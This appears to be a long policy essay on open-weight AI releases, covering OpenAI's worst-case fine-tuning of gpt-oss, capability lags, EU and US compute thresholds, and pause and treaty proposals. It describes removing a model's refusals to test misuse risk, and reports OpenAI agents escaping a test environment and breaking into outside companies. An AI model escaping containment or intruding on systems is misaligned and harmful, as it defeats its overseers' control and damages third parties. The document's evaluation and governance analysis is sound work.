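Many developers test whether the version they plan to release refuses harmful requests. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI also asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

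Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI answered these questions by acting as the attacker. They imagined a skilled group with at least a million dollars' worth of computing but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then used reinforcement learning to improve its skills. They trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

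In biology, the retrained model improved on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High". On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained model scored similarly to o3 and about three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1.

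The hacking practice had little effect. Neither version of gpt-oss completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints, and o3 also failed to do so. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High", and the company released it.

OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But it may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues note that they had little training data for some skills, and that restoring the biology text that had been filtered out might have helped more than reinforcement learning did. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though outside groups gave feedback.

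A developer can also learn about misuse by releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Today a developer might first give a small group access, or let people run some of the model's layers while keeping the rest on its own server. The second approach slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers.

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. The developers of six described some effort to make the training data safer, but only gpt-oss's developers reported testing retrained versions, and none reported a staged release. Developers may have taken precautions they did not describe.

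Staged release protects less when a lab has already published its data and code, because a well-funded outsider could train an equivalent model without waiting for the weights. It would still delay everyone who could not afford the training.

### What community labs check

For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI attacked its own models extensively, though mainly to test the filter. The team argued for releasing the models on the grounds that they were weaker than existing open-weight ones (a marginal-risk argument) and that its experiments used only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

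Ai2 publishes a safety score among the test results for its OLMo 2 chat models. Such a score measures the safety of the released version, not of versions an attacker could make from it. It can also miss changes during training, such as the loss of refusals that Goodfire traced to Ai2's preference data.

Marin has said the least about safety. According to a copy of Marin's model description, its 32-billion-parameter model "has not undergone safety tuning or evaluation" and should be used with caution. NVIDIA's *Marin 8B Instruct* (2025) presents the smaller model as a research artefact to which others can add their own safety measures.

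Marin could reasonably argue that releasing its 32-billion-parameter model added little risk, because the model trailed Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on general tests and Qwen's weights were already public. A modest check would be to run public biology and hacking tests on both the new model and the strongest open-weight ones. Most community labs probably can't afford OpenAI's full exercise, whose hypothetical attacker had a computing budget of at least $1 million, more than a third of what EleutherAI spends in a year.

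Community labs also need to consider what they publish besides weights. Kapoor and colleagues designed their test for models with public weights, whether or not the developer releases anything else. Even if a lab's own model is harmless, its complete training recipe could help another group build a stronger one. That group would still need the computers to train it, so the recipe would matter most to organisations that have money but lack experience.

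### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, defenders have that long to prepare for abilities they have already seen in closed models. Estimates of the lag depend on what researchers measure:

| Measurement | Subject | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
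| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models since January 2026 had trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points on an index that combines many tests. That is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Public tests may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. It cautioned that poor hosting of open models by outside companies may have exaggerated the difference.

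AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

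AISI's figures show the gap narrowing, but they do not show whether open models will match the large advance that closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, though it is based on different tests. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

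All of these leading open-weight models come from companies, and community labs are further behind. Adding Epoch AI's four months to Marin's estimate of Snowball's lag would put Snowball 13 to 19 months behind closed models. The true figure is probably higher, because Marin compared Snowball only with open-weight models of similar size, and the best ones are much larger. Attackers are therefore unlikely to gain much from a community lab's weights that they can't already get from other downloadable models. That could change if companies stopped publishing their strongest models, because community labs would then be closer to the open frontier even if their own models hadn't improved.

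### Which laws apply to a non-profit

The European Union's AI Act covers developers outside the EU who supply models there, and a lab is not exempt just because it is a non-profit or gives its models away. The Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, but a lab would struggle to claim this exemption for a model it offers to everyone for any purpose.

Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Act partly exempts open models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. It is less clear whether a RAIL licence, with its list of forbidden uses, would qualify. The exemption mostly disappears if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk:

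| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators and businesses that use the model | Exempt | Required |
| Representative in the EU, for a developer based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and protection against theft | Does not apply | Required |

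The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations of training compute as a rough starting point for these duties. Pythia and the *Deep Ignorance* models fall below that level. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, about four times what Marin's largest run used, although the Commission can also designate a smaller model. Community labs therefore mainly need a training-data summary and a copyright policy. The summary should be easy for a lab that already publishes its data, but the copyright policy could be harder, because the lab must respect website owners' machine-readable requests not to mine their content.

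American state laws are further from affecting these labs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 40 times the number used to train Marin's largest model. A non-profit that trained such a model would have to publish a report when it released a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets large frontier developers.

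These thresholds are easy to apply, but training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Snowball, which Marin ranks level with gpt-oss, took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations to train by the usual rule of thumb, roughly one-eightieth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

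## Open labs, closed labs and pause advocates, 2023 to 2026

Current laws impose few requirements on community labs, whose models fall well below the thresholds for the strictest rules. Pause advocates want far lower thresholds, and some want to ban all training above them. Their dispute with open labs became public in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.

### A pause or a public supercomputer

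On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs would write shared safety rules that outside experts could check. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed the letter, although his company had helped to fund LAION and EleutherAI.

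A week later LAION launched a petition for nearly the opposite. It called on the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a public research facility, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with at least 100,000 AI processors. Researchers would use it to train large open models, so that the public would not depend on a few companies.

LAION's proposed facility could have matched Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute in about six days if each processor sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. FLI's signatories wanted nobody to train a model more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. LAION also took the danger seriously, and its petition proposed that the riskiest work take place in laboratories with graded security levels, like those for research on diseases.

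The six-month pause that FLI's letter called for would hardly have affected open labs. None was close to GPT-4 in 2023, and three years later Marin's largest run still used about an eighth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The pause would have stopped a few companies and given everyone else some time to catch up.

Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same of closed ones. They argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that hasty regulation could concentrate power, and they called it naive to think only tight company control could protect society. They were replying to people who wanted to keep powerful models inside a few companies, and offered much less of a response to those who thought no company should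 build them either.

### Connor Leahy's change of position

EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy signed FLI's letter. Later that year he spoke at the British summit and worked with ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, to persuade governments to pause development of AI with general human-level ability. In March 2026 he announced that his company, Conjecture, was winding down and that he would become ControlAI's US director.

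His main reason is that people may lose control of AI. He argues that if developers build systems better than humans at manipulation, business, politics and science, and cannot control them, the future will belong to those systems. He also distrusts training chatbots on human preferences, the usual way of making them behave. In his view, this puts a smiling mask on a model that remains alien underneath, and an unexpected prompt can make the mask slip.

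Leahy changed his position less than it appears. He withheld his own copy of GPT-2 in 2019, and the EleutherAI essay whose argument he supported in 2021 defended the release only of models on the scale of GPT-3.

His view of what anyone can do about dangerous models changed more. In 2021 he argued that EleutherAI's restraint would change little. That argument is reasonable for a small lab that can't stop its rivals, but it fails for a government, and even more so for a group of governments acting together, because they might be able to stop every lab.

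EleutherAI still shares part of his concern. It describes AI as "both highly promising and potentially dangerous" on its website, but rejects leaving decisions about AI to the employees of a few companies that develop it for profit.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

FLI's next major call, published on 22 October 2025, was for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at practically all intellectual work. The prohibition would have no fixed end date and would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories on the first day. The AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates.

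Unlike the 2023 letter, which named a model that labs should not exceed, the 2025 statement named only the result to avoid. This probably made the statement easier to sign, but a lab can't use it to tell whether its next training run is allowed.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He added that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

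A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun human understanding and control. They also wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

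The blogger Zvi counted 1,224 signatories the next day and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the letter as a request for help in building the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. The Decoder pointed out that the letter did not call for a pause and that its signatories disagreed with one another.

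Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

### Who signed the letter for open weights

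Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, another group of companies published a letter with a different request to Washington. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that the letter appeared four days after news that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models.

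*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued that downloadable models increase competition, lower costs and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It acknowledged that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace altered copies, but opposed restrictions it called premature. It also asked the government to help researchers and start-ups get computing power and to invest in shared datasets and tests.

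The first version had 25 signatories. A later version, which Microsoft hosts, lists about 270.

| Organisation | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta | Signed | Signed |
| Hugging Face, Mozilla | Signed | Signed |
| EleutherAI | Absent | Signed |
| Open Athena (Marin's partner) | Absent | Signed |
| Prime Intellect, Nous Research | Absent | Signed |
| OpenAI, Google | Absent | Signed |
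| Anthropic | Absent | Absent |
| Ai2, LAION | Absent | Absent |

*Public Intelligence*, a post on the argmin blog, claimed that the whole technology sector except Anthropic had signed the letter. That is an exaggeration, since Apple is also missing from the later list of signatories, and a company's absence does not prove that it disagreed. On the day the letter appeared, Ai2 published its own essay arguing that universities and small laboratories need continued access to open models, data and code.

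The letter united groups that mean different things by openness. It defends open weights, which would suit a company that keeps its data and code secret. The argmin post welcomed the letter but also called for American investment in models with open code and open training text. It argued that if companies may train on copyrighted books and websites under fair use, open developers should have access to the same material. EleutherAI instead limited the Common Pile to public-domain and openly licensed work.

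### Commercial reasons for openness

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted that the signatories were acting on principle alone. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit builds software tools on other companies' models and wants cheaper ones. OpenAI sells closed models, but it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

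On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He wrote that such a release would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to find funding. The email became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison (2026) reproduced the passage.

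Altman's email was a proposal, and OpenAI did not release another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. But the mechanism he described is plausible. EleutherAI stopped trying to build the largest models partly because Meta and others had released theirs. A free model from a rich company gives researchers something to study, but it also weakens a smaller lab's case for funding to build its own.

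Open releases do not always intensify competition. They can give rivals a better starting point, as DeepSeek's did, but they can also lead funders to conclude that a rival is unnecessary. Neither effect depends on whether the company releasing the model cares about openness.

### Concentrated power and independent study

Open labs make the political argument that a few companies should not control a technology everyone will come to rely on. In Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*, Nathan Lambert compares future AI to electricity and argues that openness is one of the few ways to limit the wealth and power it will give its owners. He thinks commercial and international rivalry makes a pause impractical. He proposes building a fully open model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years, for $100 million to $500 million. Even so, he expects the corporations to win and hopes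 only to limit the extent of their victory.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, also worries about concentrated power. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They argue that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it at all. They argue that a halt would prevent this and give the public time to decide who should govern such systems.

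This is a serious reply to open labs because publishing weights does not give people the means to train or run the most powerful systems. Grok 4 was trained with about 200 times as much compute as Marin's largest model. Openness can reduce companies' control over the AI people use today, but it is much less likely to stop one company from building something far more capable first.

The treaty would itself concentrate power. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its governing council, and either could veto decisions by the technical body. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. They propose safeguards such as narrow legal authority, and consider the risk smaller than that of leaving superintelligence to a private company. People who expect superintelligence soon may accept that tradeoff,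 but those who doubt it will arrive would see the treaty as giving two governments new powers to prevent a danger that doesn't exist.

Open labs also argue that outsiders must be able to study AI without its developers' permission. Ai2 cites one example in which researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Customers of closed labs could not check this for the models they pay for. A team from Northeastern and Johns Hopkins universities also used Olmo models to study demographic bias in medical applications.

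Pause advocates can accept all of this and still oppose training larger models, since researchers could keep studying the existing ones. The strength of that reply depends on what researchers want to study. Many studies of memorisation or bias need only a small model, but Pythia showed that some effects appear only above a certain size. If dangerous abilities also appear only in the largest models, researchers limited to smaller ones may be unable to study them. Pause advocates would answer that this is a reason not to create those abilities.

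### Misuse and what a closed lab can take back

Amodei replied to the industry letter in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Amodei denied some critics' accusation that the company wanted to ban its competition. He called harmless open-weight models a public good and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals.

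Amodei disagreed with the letter on safety. Its signatories had argued that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. He thought it at least as likely that attackers would gain more. His example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He also noted that nobody can withdraw published weights.

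The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out that the Hugging Face incident involved no open weights, since a closed lab had lost control of its own agents. The firm also criticised Amodei's concern about China. Because Anthropic sells models to American defence customers, the firm read his concern as an argument about which state should have powerful AI. It thought this might be sound American policy but was not an argument about safety.

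The incident is good evidence that keeping weights private does not make a model safe, but weaker evidence for releasing them. Once OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, it could stop its own training. If thousands of people had been running the same model on their own machines, OpenAI could only have asked them to stop.

Amodei proposed mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs that a model might act against its developers' wishes. He supported industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups. Most community labs would probably be exempt, because their models trail the leading open-weight ones and so add little marginal risk. A lab that made rapid progress would need to check whether it was still exempt,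 which is another reason to run at least some tests.

Distillation is also a point of disagreement. The industry letter defends it as a common technique. Amodei wants governments to crack down on large-scale operations that copy American models. He says these operations help Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier. According to the argmin post, companies that claim fair use for their own training cannot object when others train on their models' outputs.

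Both Amodei and the letter's signatories favour targeted legal measures, so the practical question is what those measures would prohibit. Open-R1 trained its models on answers from a model that DeepSeek had released for anyone to use. A rule against secretly collecting millions of answers from a paid service need not affect the project, but a broad rule against distillation could.

### The case for stopping first

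MIRI argues that pre-release tests come too late. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Before training, a government needs to watch only large clusters of chips. Afterwards it must also control everyone who has a copy of the model and a computer able to run it, which may be impossible if the weights are public.

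Their second concern is competition. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Each developer therefore has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop. Open labs increase the number of developers who would have to agree to stop, and their published methods help newcomers start competing.

MIRI's argument doesn't depend on disaster being certain. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and argue that societies don't tolerate risks nearly that high elsewhere. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. These estimates are opinions about an unprecedented event, so they are a better reason for caution than for a particular limit on computing.

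Lambert objects that AI is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and argues that societies should prepare for it to be everywhere. Scher and colleagues reply that training frontier models still takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories. Both could be right about different periods. Frontier training is visible today, but better methods will reduce the number of chips a given model needs. Scher and colleagues warn that delay would make their plan less effective, and accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

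### Would Marin's 535-billion-parameter run be legal?

The draft treaty sets limits that can be compared with real training runs. Parties could not allow any run above 10²⁴ operations in their territory. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, gives the same figures.

Marin's largest run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times the limit. It would be illegal. To comply, Marin could have trained the same model on about 7.2 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion:

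10²⁴ / (6 × 2.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 7.2 × 10¹²

At a constant speed, it would have reached that point a little over four weeks into the 11-week run. Marin could instead have kept all 18 trillion tokens and cut the active parameters from 23 billion to about 9 billion.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Status of an identical new run |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 5 × 10²¹ | Free to proceed |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 5.7 × 10²² | Needs approval |
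| Marin's Snowball | 1.2 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Marin 8B | 6.1 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| OLMo 2 32B, Marin 32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

The cap is a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because better methods get more out of each operation. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at the limit three years from now would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. They describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise.

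The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluation or medicine, but Marin would find it hard to claim such an exception for a general-purpose model. People could still use a model trained before the treaty took effect, because the treaty would not apply retroactively. Any later training of that model would count as post-training, which has a separate limit of 10²³ operations. Marin could train its new model on about 720 billion more tokens within that limit.

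The draft's approval process would also change how an open lab works. A lab would submit its code and data before training, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, so a single inspector could block a run. An earlier version, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, treated 30 days without a reply as approval unless the inspectors' agency extended the period.

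Marin already publishes most of what inspectors would want to read, so disclosure would be a smaller burden for it than for OpenAI. Marin would have more difficulty with its habit of changing a model during training, because inspectors would approve a set of small changes in advance and every technique would have to appear on an official list. The treaty would have banned the unstable 32-billion-parameter run outright, but a smaller run with the same fault could have needed permission for each repair.

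Governments would use the hardware controls to catch labs that ignored the limits. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about 15 days to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A university group could therefore do small experiments without being monitored, but a secret run on the scale of Marin's would take about ten years.

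### Research that nobody could share

For open labs, the treaty's limits on research may matter more than its limit on computing. Its governing bodies could prohibit work on methods that greatly increase general AI abilities or greatly reduce the computing they require. Countries in the treaty would then have to stop people from doing or sharing such work. The draft lists decentralised training as a restricted area, which would directly affect Prime Intellect and Nous Research.

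Marin's position is less certain. Hall estimated that the project's mixture-of-experts design needed 6.7 times less computation to reach a given loss than its own older one. Scher and colleagues cite a similar figure, 7.2 times, for the transformer as an example of the sudden progress they fear. But mixture-of-experts models were already common, so an official might reasonably decide that Marin had caught up with known methods rather than advanced the field.

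Publication would still be a problem. Marin invites outsiders to try new architectures and training algorithms in public. Under the draft treaty, a contributor could not safely post a promising result before knowing whether officials would restrict it.

Some of the same research could also improve the treaty. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do than by training compute, but say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Marin's Delphi forecasts of loss and ordinary test scores address a simpler version of this problem. Forecasting whether a model could help with a cyberattack would be far harder, but success would let regulators use a less crude rule than a cap on training compute. But a lab could also use the same forecasts to train powerful models more cheaply.

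### Where the camps overlap

The three camps agree most readily on research into models that already exist. EleutherAI develops safeguards that are meant to survive retraining and studies failures such as deception and flattery. It also runs a pretraining safety programme with FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Amodei cited work by Anthropic and AE Studio on new ways to train safer open-weight models. The draft treaty permits research that neither advances AI towards superintelligence nor weakens enforcement, which should cover most studies of how current models fail.

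They also all want outsiders to test AI, though they disagree about what should follow from a bad result.

| Question | Open labs | Anthropic | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main danger? | A few companies control AI and nobody else can study it | Authoritarian governments and misuse | Superintelligence that humans cannot control |
| May a lab train a larger model? | Yes, preferably in public | Yes, though the industry should coordinate its pace | Only below a fixed limit |
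| May it publish the weights? | Usually | Yes, if tests show the model is safe enough | The limits apply mainly to training |
| Who has the final say? | The lab | The lab, subject to mandatory tests | Governments, led by the US and China |

Members of the same camp hold different positions, so no column describes all of them. OpenAI signed the letter for open weights and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within days. These positions are compatible, since a company can support downloadable models at today's level and still want a way to slow the next generation. Anthropic endorsed only *Pacing the Frontier*. Among open labs, BigScience forbade harmful uses of BLOOM, while others use licences with no such conditions.

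Pause advocates disagree about what to stop and for how long. FLI asked for six months in 2023 and an indefinite prohibition in 2025. *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the ability to slow down. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already included a moratorium above a threshold, and MIRI's researchers have since added detailed controls on chips and research. They think a halt might need to last for decades. Some people who share their fears would prefer slow, supervised progress to a long stop followed by a rush, and complain that the treaty has no exit plan. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, including years of demonstrated success in making AI systems safe, but leave the details to future governments.
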